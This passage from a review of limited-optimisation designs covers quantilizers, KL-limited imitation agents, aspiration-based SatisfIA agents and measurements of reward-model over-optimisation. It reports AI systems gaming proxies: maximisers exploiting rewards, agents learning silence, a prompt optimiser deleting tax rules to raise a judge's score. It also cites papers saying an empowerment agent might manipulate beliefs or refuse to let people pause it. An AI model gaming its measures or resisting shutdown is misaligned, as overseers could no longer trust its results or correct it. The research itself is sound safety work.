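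Quantilizing a whole policy at once is safer, but it allows little selection at each choice. To keep the overall factor at 10 over ten separate choices, each *q* would have to be about 0.79, which discards only the worst fifth of the options. Over a thousand choices, it would have to be about 0.998.

### An optimiser with a few bits

One objection to quantilizers is that they are equivalent to maximisers that can output only about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits. Safety researchers had already found that restricting an AI system's output was an unsatisfactory safeguard.

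The argument for the equivalence assumes that a plan is a random string of bits, read as a program. A plan that takes *n* bits to specify turns up about once in 2<sup>*n*</sup> draws, so a quantilizer with *q* near 2<sup>−*n*</sup> will score about as well as the best *n*-bit plan. Conversely, a maximiser could use a fixed random-number generator to list about 2<sup>*n*</sup> plans. At least one will probably be in the top 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of all plans, and its position in the list takes only about *n* bits to specify. Each planner can therefore match the other's score, give or take a constant number of bits.

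This seems right about scores, but it isn't a strong argument against quantilizers in general, because nobody would trust a base distribution of random programs. If the base distribution imitates a person, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.25 is like an imitator whose random choices a maximiser can influence by two bits. The maximiser can roughly choose among four things the person might have done, which gives it much less freedom than if it could use the two bits to send any message.

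### Building another agent

A satisficer might meet its threshold by building a maximiser. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this, because building a maximiser isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If people would hardly ever hand a decision to a maximiser, a quantilizer based on their behaviour won't do so often either.

*Embedded Agency* makes the opposite point, that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both claims can be true, because the protection comes entirely from how rare plans that launch a powerful optimiser are in the base distribution. If one plan in 10,000 launches one, and these plans score highest, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 launches one 1% of the time. If the base distribution instead comes from software engineers who launch optimising agents in one plan out of ten, even a quantilizer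 with *q* at 0.1 might always launch one.

### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a maximiser could exploit.

| Task | Proxy | True objective | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, in which a car must climb out of a valley | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, in which a simulated body must move forward | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
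| Video Pinball, an Atari game | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

For each task, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction, *q*. Carey also trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement-learning agent to maximise the proxy. The description of the method lists values of *q* from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results also include 0.1 and 0.01. The results cover five training runs with different random seeds.

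All three maximisers exploited their proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. In every task, the quantilizers did better than the maximiser on the true objective.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger *q* didn't. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines is too generous.

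The theory predicted a different pattern, since quantilizing has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one task of the three where the omitted part can't be beneficial. But the guarantee assumes that the planner samples exactly from the top fraction, and these networks learned from limited data. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which may help explain why Hopper was the exception. The experiments support quantilizing over maximising a bad proxy, but they are weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

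### When the base distribution is an imitation

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a trusted person might do, so in practice the base distribution has to be a learned model of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that relying on a learned model can undermine the safeguard. They study agents whose KL divergence from the base distribution is limited. A quantilizer's divergence is at most log(1/*q*), or 4.6 nats when *q* is 0.01, so a KL limit is a looser version of the same restriction.

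A careful imitator can't be certain what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. Suppose the town's treasurer would never empty its bank account, but the imitator gives this a probability of one in 10,000. If emptying the account scores highest, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 does it 1% of the time. The bound allows this because it is 100 times the imitator's probability, even though the treasurer would never do it.

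Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of a person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each model of the person and any event that has never happened, another model makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts that the person will pursue a nearly maximal reward. Both models fit the data so far equally well. The altered model's program is only slightly longer, because it must also describe the event, the reward and how much reward to aim for.

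If this takes 40 extra bits, the altered models keep at least 2<sup>−40</sup> of the total weight. Once the event occurs, the agent can pursue a nearly maximal reward for the rest of its life, with a total divergence of at most about 40 bits (28 nats). The same fact about unprecedented events keeps Ebtekar and Cohen's agent cautious, because the agent can never rule out that such events lead to disaster.

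More demonstrations barely help. They will include some of the simple events that haven't happened yet, but Cohen and colleagues prove that new ones keep turning up. Over time, the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They still consider KL divergence a better thing to limit than total variation distance, which measures the difference between two probabilities instead of their ratio. A limit on total variation distance lets an agent give some probability to an action that even a perfect model of the person would rule out.

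To see whether the problem occurs in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's replies and served as the agent's base distribution. The agent's reward was a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

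The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the second model rates as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral also predicts more silence once the conversation has fallen silent. With 20 nats of divergence, the agent could reliably produce silence, and with 10 it had moderate success.

A limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that its base distribution does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent is further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it.

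When they asked GPT-3.5 to compare the transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching above that of the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of comparisons and above that of the 20-nat agents in 88.7%. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often as in the shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often, although the divergence per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total divergence. In the example of the ten departments, too, a small amount of selection at each step added up.

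The experiment tests only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the result doesn't show that imitators give extra probability to reward-seeking as such. The researchers trained only three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it hadn't learned to get much reward. Mixtral is also only a rough stand-in for the ideal imitator.

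Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. As long as the set includes the correct model, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it, so a limit on how far the agent can depart from the imitator also limits how far it can depart from the person. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help, which it does less and less often. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it, and the peer-reviewed 2025 version of their paper still presents it as a theoretical alternative.

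In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, we can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. The first commenter thought that rewards extrapolate further, since a person can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have taken some of the steps that led to it. That seems right, but a score that can be applied to unfamiliar plans can still be inaccurate for them. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and aim for performance that is decently superhuman without being catastrophic.

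## Agents that aim for a target value in expectation

A quantilizer still treats a higher score as better, and it needs a base distribution that people trust. Agents in the SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, do neither. A user gives the agent an *aspiration*, a target value or range for some measurement, and the agent acts so that the expected result meets it. For example, a climate-management system might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The measurement doesn't have to be something people want more of, so overshooting is as much a failure as falling short.

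Suppose an agent has two actions, with expected returns of 4 and 12, and an aspiration of 10. Neither action meets the aspiration, but a random mixture does if the agent takes the second action with probability

*p* = (10 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.75

and the first with probability 0.25. A maximiser would always take the second action, and so might a satisficer that required an expected return of at least 10. If a third action had an expected return of exactly 10, the aspiring agent could simply take that.

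The project has the same goal as Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, except that the upper and lower limits are equal. It adds a way to meet the target over a long series of choices.

### Passing the target from step to step

The agent needs a *world model*, which gives the probability of each possible next state after every action. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the highest expected total it could still get from each state:

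*V*<sub>max</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*<sub>max</sub>(*s*, *a*), where *Q*<sub>max</sub>(*s*, *a*) = E[gain + *V*<sub>max</sub>(next state)].

It finds the lowest expected total the same way, using a minimum instead of the maximum. The two totals are the ends of the state's *feasible range*, and each action has a feasible range too.

An agent could meet any target in the range by tossing a weighted coin at the start, then either maximising or minimising throughout. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post by the project team, warns that this would be catastrophic. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the average temperature correct.

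The team's algorithm chooses more moderate actions where it can. In each state, the agent does the following:

1. It gives each action its own aspiration, which is the current aspiration or, if that lies outside the action's feasible range, the nearest value inside it.
2. It picks one action whose aspiration is at or below the current one, and another whose aspiration is at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their aspirations average out to the current one.
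4. It acts, observes the next state and rescales the aspiration. If the action's aspiration was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new one is a quarter of the way up the next state's range.

The post's example is a robot butler that shops for apples. The robot can walk to the market, which always gets it there before closing time, take public transport, which gets it there in time two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The feasible range for the expected number of apples is therefore 3 to 6 at the market, 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport and 0 for staying at home.

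Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples and the robot can stay at home or take the bus. The range for taking the bus includes 2.5, so the robot always takes it. Because 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the aspiration at the market becomes 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. The robot meets this by buying two packs with 25% probability and one pack otherwise. If the bus is late, the aspiration becomes 0. The robot therefore gets an average of 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

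If the robot instead considers walking or staying at home, the aspirations are 3 for walking and 0 for staying at home. It walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6. The table compares these plans with the coin toss between maximising and minimising.

| Plan | Chance of 0 apples | Chance of 3 apples | Chance of 6 apples | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay at home | 17% | 83% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
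| Take the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Maximise or minimise | 58% | 0% | 42% | 2.5 | 8.75 |

Rescaling the target makes the successful trips compensate for the failed ones. A robot that instead subtracted what it had gained so far from its target would still have a target of 2.5 apples when it arrived at the market by bus. That is less than the smallest pack, so it would buy three, and its average over all trips would be only 2.

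### What the guarantee covers

The team proves that the expected total equals the aspiration if the world model predicts the next states correctly and the starting aspiration is feasible. The proof assumes a finite world in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. It works backwards from the end to show that the random choice in step 3 and the rescaling in step 4 both preserve the average.

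The agent can miss its target if its model is wrong. For example, if the bus actually reaches the market only one time in three, the bus plan yields an average of 1.25 apples. The guarantee also covers only the chosen measurement. An agent whose evaluator counts apples from a stock record could meet its target by falsifying the record, much as an empty list from GenProg passed every sorting test. SatisfIA presents aspirations as a response to Goodhart's law, but they remove only the incentive to push a faulty measure to an extreme, and the measure is still faulty.

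The agent may also have to act like a maximiser for part of a task. If it takes an action whose range lies entirely below its aspiration, it has to maximise its expected total from then on. The team suggests calculating the ranges from two more moderate policies instead of the maximising and minimising ones. That would avoid more extreme actions, but it would also narrow the set of targets the agent could reach.

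The step-by-step method requires far less computation than comparing whole policies. A task with 100 states and three actions in each has 300 state-action pairs, but about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> complete policies, each assigning one action to every state. A quantilizer that ranked complete policies would have to choose among all of them. Expected totals add up from step to step, so the aspiring agent can make each choice separately and still control the total.

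### Ranges and several measurements at once

An exact target requires a precisely balanced plan, so the team also allows a range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measurements. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the measurements into a single score. The user decides which trade-offs to allow by choosing the set of acceptable averages.

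An agent with one measurement works between two reference policies, those with the highest and lowest expected results, and an agent with *d* measurements needs *d* + 1. For two measurements, the expected results of the three reference policies form a triangle, and the agent can reach any point inside it by mixing the policies. At each step, the agent picks one action freely, then mixes in enough of the others to keep the average inside the acceptable set. To do this, it shifts the set to fit each action and shrinks it if necessary.

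A measurement can also record whether an event happens. A user could ask for at least a 90% chance that a parcel arrives and at most a 1% chance that the delivery robot hits someone. This limits a harm directly, provided somebody has thought of that harm and the world model predicts it accurately.

Dima and colleagues also explain that an agent whose range extends up to the highest feasible value starts out as a satisficer, since it accepts any expected total above the lower limit. But as the range shrinks during the task, its upper end can fall below the maximum, so the agent rules out maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

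### Using the freedom that a target leaves

Usually only one policy, or a few similar ones, maximises a score, while many can meet a moderate target. The project's team wants agents to use this freedom to choose safer plans. Dima and colleagues discuss criteria that include low variance in the total score and staying close to a default policy learned from people. The team has also considered how far the final state of the world is from its starting state.

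A further criterion is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. It is the entropy of the possible futures under the policy that makes them most unpredictable, and the agent can calculate it recursively:

*H*(*s*) = ln Σ<sub>*a*</sub> e<sup>*H*(*s*, *a*)</sup>,

where *H*(*s*, *a*) is the entropy that remains after action *a*, including any randomness in the next state. If actions have certain results, this is simply the logarithm of the number of possible futures. A robot with only one possible future scores 0. A robot at a control panel that could set ten switches in any of 1,024 combinations scores about 6.9. The criterion therefore penalises something close to power in Turner's sense.

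Minimising such a criterion reintroduces optimisation. An agent that minimised variance would have the same reason to keep gathering resources as the planner that endlessly recounts its paperclips. An agent that minimised disordering potential might wreck the control panel, because broken switches leave fewer possible futures. The criteria are also proxies for safety, so a thorough search could exploit their errors.

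Even simple criteria can have the opposite of their intended effect. The team considered an agent that must collect 14 apples in a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One criterion favoured aspirations near the middle of the feasible range to avoid extreme actions, but an agent following it would harvest six apples on each of the first two days. A second criterion penalised large daily harvests directly. The agent would then do nothing for four days, harvest two apples on the fifth, and have to harvest six on each of the last two. With the two criteria added together, the agent would still harvest six on the first day. All of these rules failed because the agent applied them only one step ahead.

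Dima and colleagues advise against using any safety criterion as a quantity to minimise. They suggest choosing each candidate action *a* with a probability proportional to

e<sup>−*βg*(*a*)</sup>,

where *g*(*a*) is a weighted sum of the criteria and *β* sets how strongly the agent favours low values. If two actions score 1 and 3, the first is about 7 times as likely when *β* is 1, and about 485 million times as likely when *β* is 10. So the designer hasn't removed optimisation pressure but has moved it to the safety criteria, where *β* controls it.

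A low *β* is also risky if dangerous actions greatly outnumber safe ones. If each safe action is 100 times as likely as each dangerous one, but there are 1,000 dangerous actions for every safe one, the agent will choose a dangerous action about 91% of the time. Dima and colleagues say that a random adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. But Heitzig has acknowledged elsewhere that dangerous actions may not be rare enough for this to hold, so he wants explicit safety criteria as well as randomness.

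### Teaching an agent to hit its target

The project began with agents that learn from experience instead of planning with a given world model. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports the results of a two-month internship in 2023, which Heitzig supervised as part of a bachelor's degree project at PIK. Q-learning estimates each action's expected future return by trial and error, and the experiments used neural-network versions of it.

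The agents learned three tasks: a bandit problem with noisy rewards and two small grid worlds. One grid world was a boat race and the other was an empty room with an exit. The rewards were scaled so that the maximising policy's return was 1.

The simplest agent aimed for a fixed fraction of the way between its worst and best actions at every step. Its return rose in proportion to this fraction in the bandit problem. The relationship looked quadratic in the boat race and the empty room, though it was noisy in the empty room. A designer therefore couldn't predict the return from the fraction alone. In one small example from the post, a fraction λ leads to an expected return of 20λ<sup>2</sup>, so aiming halfway yields 5 instead of 10.

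The second design rescaled its aspiration, as the planning algorithm does. Training was unstable because the agent's early estimates were too low. In the bandit problem, these estimates made the target seem hard to reach, so the agent took the best options at the start of each episode and overshot. Later in training, it learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each episode, which eventually brought the average close to the target. Subtracting rewards from the target worked better in practice because it let the agent recover from an overshoot.

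A third design trained its upper and lower estimates separately. After 100,000 training steps, its behaviour had settled but its estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction in the bandit problem and the boat race, but the design still performed poorly in the empty room. This may be because one estimate came mostly from an agent lingering in a corner and the other from an agent heading for the exit, though the project hadn't tested this explanation.

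These results point to a disadvantage of aspirations. A maximiser needs only to rank its actions correctly, whereas an aspiring agent needs accurate values. Suppose two actions have true returns of 4 and 12, but the agent has learned values of 2 and 6. A maximiser still picks the better action. An agent with an aspiration of 5 takes the second action 75% of the time and gets an average true return of 10, twice its target.

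The experiments measured whether agents hit their targets but did not test whether this protected anyone from a faulty reward. The team then switched to planning with a given world model, which worked much better. Dima and colleagues report preliminary evidence that learning can also work when there is only one measurement.

### Objections and Heitzig's replies

One commenter on Heitzig's research agenda doubted that the idea of a non-optimising agent was coherent. If an agent's choices are consistent enough that nobody can trick it into losing money by trading in circles, some utility function describes them, so it might be clearer to ask what the agent maximises.

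Heitzig replied that such a function always exists in a trivial sense. Any program "maximises" the function that assigns 1 to the output it produces and 0 to every other output, but it didn't choose its output by searching for the maximum. He objects to agents that start with a function and search for its highest value. This seems right for over-optimisation, since the danger comes from searching among plans for high scores, and a function that someone constructs afterwards plays no part in that search.

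Another commenter argued that the problem is conflicting goals rather than maximisation, because an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still try to stop people from interfering. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and said that a system should refuse a task like this. He describes aspirations as potentially necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

He also doubts that Turner's argument about power-seeking applies to his agents, because he thinks it assumes a random choice from a set of policies. His conclusion seems right, but for a different reason. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers procedures that use only expected utilities, so it doesn't cover an agent that also considers disordering potential.

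An agent can meet a target on average and still produce extreme outcomes. This hardly matters for weekly shopping. If a household eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, it can set each week's target for apples bought at 26 minus its current stock, and surpluses and shortages will roughly cancel out. But an ice age would do harm that a later warm period could not cancel out.

Like Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, the agent can combine a modest target with a tiny chance of an extreme action. Suppose a flaw in the robot's evaluator would make it count one action at the market as a million apples. With an aspiration of 3.75, the robot could buy one pack nearly every time and exploit the flaw about once in 1.3 million visits. The basic algorithm allows this pair of actions because the agent can pick any two candidates that meet the conditions.

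The project's answer is to specify more than the average. A user could also require a standard deviation of at most 3 apples and at least a 95% chance of having ten or more. The team's illustration also requires the fifth percentile of the number of surviving humans to be at least 8 billion. This would still permit almost a 5% chance of killing everyone, so how well these conditions protect against bad outcomes depends on the numbers the user chooses.

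Heitzig uses a similar approach to stop agents from pursuing certainty. The user asks for a probability of success well below 100%, so the agent has no reason to keep raising it, for example by recounting the paperclips forever. But the user has to accept some failures that the agent could have prevented.

Heitzig argues that an agent can avoid maximising without being too weak to be useful, and that maximising an imperfect measure tends to produce poor results anyway. A user can set a demanding target, but this leaves the agent less freedom. If the robot aims for 3 apples on average, it can walk to the market and buy one pack, but if it aims for 5.9, it has to follow the maximiser's plan of walking and buying two packs at least 95% of the time, because the next-best plan averages only 4. The design therefore offers the most protection when the task is easy compared with what the agent could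 do.

### From aspirations to human power

The project's series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, covers the basic algorithm, the safety criteria and the problem of complexity. The team published a slightly corrected version of Dima and colleagues' paper in February 2025. Heitzig's later work takes a different approach. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an agent that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide variety of goals. The agent "softly" maximises a measure of this power, so it favours higher values but pursues the maximum less strictly than an ordinary maximiser.

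In 2024 the project's main working hypothesis was that a powerful AI system must not try to maximise any function of the state of the world. The 2025 paper's soft maximisation relaxes this, since more human power always scores higher on its measure. The new approach also depends more on choosing the right measure, because it combines several human goals and people into a single score, which the aspiration-based design deliberately avoided.

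*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) continues this work and considers how to distribute power fairly between people and over time. Both papers say that, as side effects, the agent might manipulate people's beliefs, redistribute power between them or sometimes refuse to let them pause or destroy it. The 2025 paper adds that it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. But the agent would rely on its own measure of human power, and if that measure were faulty, people would need to be able to pause the agent.

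So far, the evidence for the new approach comes from analysing simple situations and a learning experiment in a grid world. The 2025 paper calls for tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people, and for thorough, independent attempts to find failures.

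## Measurements of limited optimisation in trained systems

Testing whether a limit reduces over-optimisation requires knowing the true value of the plans a system selects, which nobody knows in ordinary use. Researchers therefore pick one evaluator and treat its output, called the *gold* score, as the true objective. They train a second evaluator, the proxy, to predict the gold evaluator's judgements from a limited number of examples. A system then optimises the proxy while the researchers track the gold score.

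This method shows only where the proxy differs from the gold evaluator. If the gold evaluator itself overrates long or flattering answers, the experiment will count them as successes.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the experiment that later work builds on, which used language models that answer written instructions. The gold evaluator was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold evaluator compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies were trained on 90% of these comparisons.

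Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy by best-of-*n* (picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers) and by reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* the divergence in nats is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so 1,000 answers correspond to about 5.9 nats and 60,000 to about 10.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. If *R* is the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted the results well:

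- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

The formulas also imply that a rough limit is good enough, provided that it is in the right region. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at 19 answers, any number from 6 to 85 would keep at least 90% of the maximum gain. Half the gain would be gone by about 920 answers, and all of it by about 8,100. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

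That region depends on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method would be wrong for the other. The region depends less on the size of the language model. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

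Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence during training. The penalty limited how far training went, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed errors gives a separate reason not to rely on the penalty.

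Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better within the training data, so the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, even when the extra length adds nothing. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed errors a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues don't think their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they advise caution in applying the curves to systems that can.

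Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

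### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied many small tasks instead of one large system. The tasks included crossing a grid, avoiding a cliff and moving through randomly generated networks of states. For each task, they drew two reward functions at random, treated the first as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

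The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This is weak evidence about how often real proxies fail, because the experiments made their proxies by blending random numbers, which designers don't do. But it shows that over-optimisation can happen without a language model or an evaluator with unusual flaws.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later actions less. Every policy is then a point in a shape with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction in which policies earn more reward.

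To illustrate this, suppose a person is walking across a room where the true reward increases to the north and the proxy increases in a direction 60° east of north. If they start in the middle and follow the proxy, they also move north, so both rewards rise. Suppose they then reach a wall that runs 20° south of east. They can keep increasing the proxy only by following the wall eastward, which also takes them slightly south, so the true reward falls. The proxy is the same throughout, but following it stops increasing the true reward once the wall restricts their movement.

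This leads to a stopping rule. The designer supplies *θ*, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Optimisation stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin *θ* × (the greatest possible rate of gain).

With *θ* at 60°, the walker stops when its rate of gain falls below about 0.87 of the maximum. In the open room it gains at the full rate, but along the wall the rate drops to 0.64, so it stops there. If the wall instead ran 10° north of east, the rate would be 0.94, and the walker would rightly continue.

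The rule prevented the true reward from falling in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops optimisation as soon as *any* true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even though most of them would still be rising. In about four-fifths of the original experiments, the true reward did not fall even without the rule. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward, but the rule no longer guarantees against a fall if the designer overstates that closeness. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly when avoiding a fall is essential.

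### Limits on choosing among sampled answers

More recent work focuses on best-of-*n*, partly because a developer can limit it without retraining. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* why even an accurate proxy eventually fails.

For example, suppose a proxy scores every answer correctly except one, which should score 0 but gets a perfect 1. If the language model produces that answer once in 10,000 attempts, the proxy's root-mean-square error is only 0.01. A search over ten answers finds the bad one about 0.1% of the time, and a search over 10,000 finds it 63% of the time. A proxy can therefore have a small average error and still be very wrong about the answers that an extensive search is likely to find.

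Huang and colleagues compare best-of-*n* with some better way of answering. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that its true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls short of that alternative by at most

*C*/*n* + *ε*√*n*.

*C* is larger when the model seldom produces the kinds of answers the alternative would give, and *ε* is the proxy's root-mean-square error. With more attempts, the first term shrinks because a good answer becomes more likely, but the second grows because a misleading answer does too. With *C* at 10 and *ε* at 0.01, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.19 at about 160 answers. At 10,000 answers it reaches 1, which makes the guarantee uninformative. Huang and colleagues also prove that this growing loss occurs in some cases.

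Their alternative separates the amount of sampling from the strength of selection. An answer with proxy score *r* becomes more or less likely by the factor

max(0, (*r* − *λ*)/*β*),

where the designer chooses *β*, and the algorithm calculates *λ* so that the probabilities add up to 1. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *β* is 0.02, then *λ* is 0.8. The algorithm never selects an answer that scores below 0.8. An answer that scores 0.9 becomes five times as likely as before, and one that scores 1 becomes ten times as likely.

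This is close to a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8, except that it still mildly prefers higher scores. Like the quantilizer, it limits how much the selection can increase the chance of any bad answer, here to at most a factor of ten. Drawing a million answers instead of a thousand makes the sampling more accurate but doesn't raise that maximum. Huang and colleagues prove that the true reward won't drop below a certain floor, however many answers the algorithm draws. In tests on school mathematics problems, as sampling increased, the accuracy of best-of-*n* rose and then declined, while that of the new method held up.

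Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keep best-of-*n* but look for the best value of *n*. Let *r*(*u*) be the average true reward of answers at percentile *u* of the proxy ranking. The average true reward of best-of-*n* is then

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *r*(*u*) *n u*<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*u*.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates *r* from a sample of answers with known true scores and finds the *n* at which this average stops rising. It can also tune two variations of best-of-*n*. Soft best-of-*n* draws *n* answers and chooses among them at random, favouring higher scores to an adjustable degree. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and gets very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy score and divergence.

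In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy correct for all but the highest-scoring answers, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-*n* earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50. They also trained proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons made by a gold reward model, and tested each on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers per prompt. Tuning found the peak in true reward when over-optimisation appeared, and the best setting was no selection when a proxy was consistently wrong.

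HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the bottom half of the proxy ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th and 1 above that. Under best-of-*n*, the average rises to 0.93 with six draws, falls to about 0.05 with 450 and is nearly 1 with 100,000, changing direction twice. The theorem does hold for best-of-*n* if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. That is often a sensible assumption, but HedgeTune users should check it against the calibration data.

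### Thresholds given to language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that guides a language model as it writes. It maximises one main objective, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach set thresholds. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of several standard methods, but that isn't evidence of less over-optimisation, a question the paper leaves for future research. Because SITAlign still maximises its main objective, it can exploit errors in that objective's score as long as the other scores meet their thresholds.

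*BioBlue* (Pihlakas et al., 2025) tested whether language models keep to bounded targets stated in words. In long simulations, the models had to, for example, keep a quantity close to a target or balance several needs. They often began well, which suggests that they understood the task, but in some runs they later ignored the targets and kept increasing one quantity without limit. They rarely recovered. Telling a model what is enough therefore differs from building a planner that stops there. A separate program that checks the quantity and ends the task might be more reliable, although it would still depend on measuring the right thing.

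A bad plan can also pass a threshold, as GenProg's empty list did. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to improve a score from a language-model judge. Because of a mislabelled example, the agent was marked wrong for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. The system then deleted the rules on tax compliance, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. In another case, a fault in the program that read the judge's verdicts led the system to promote a set of instructions stripped of essential content over every legitimate alternative.

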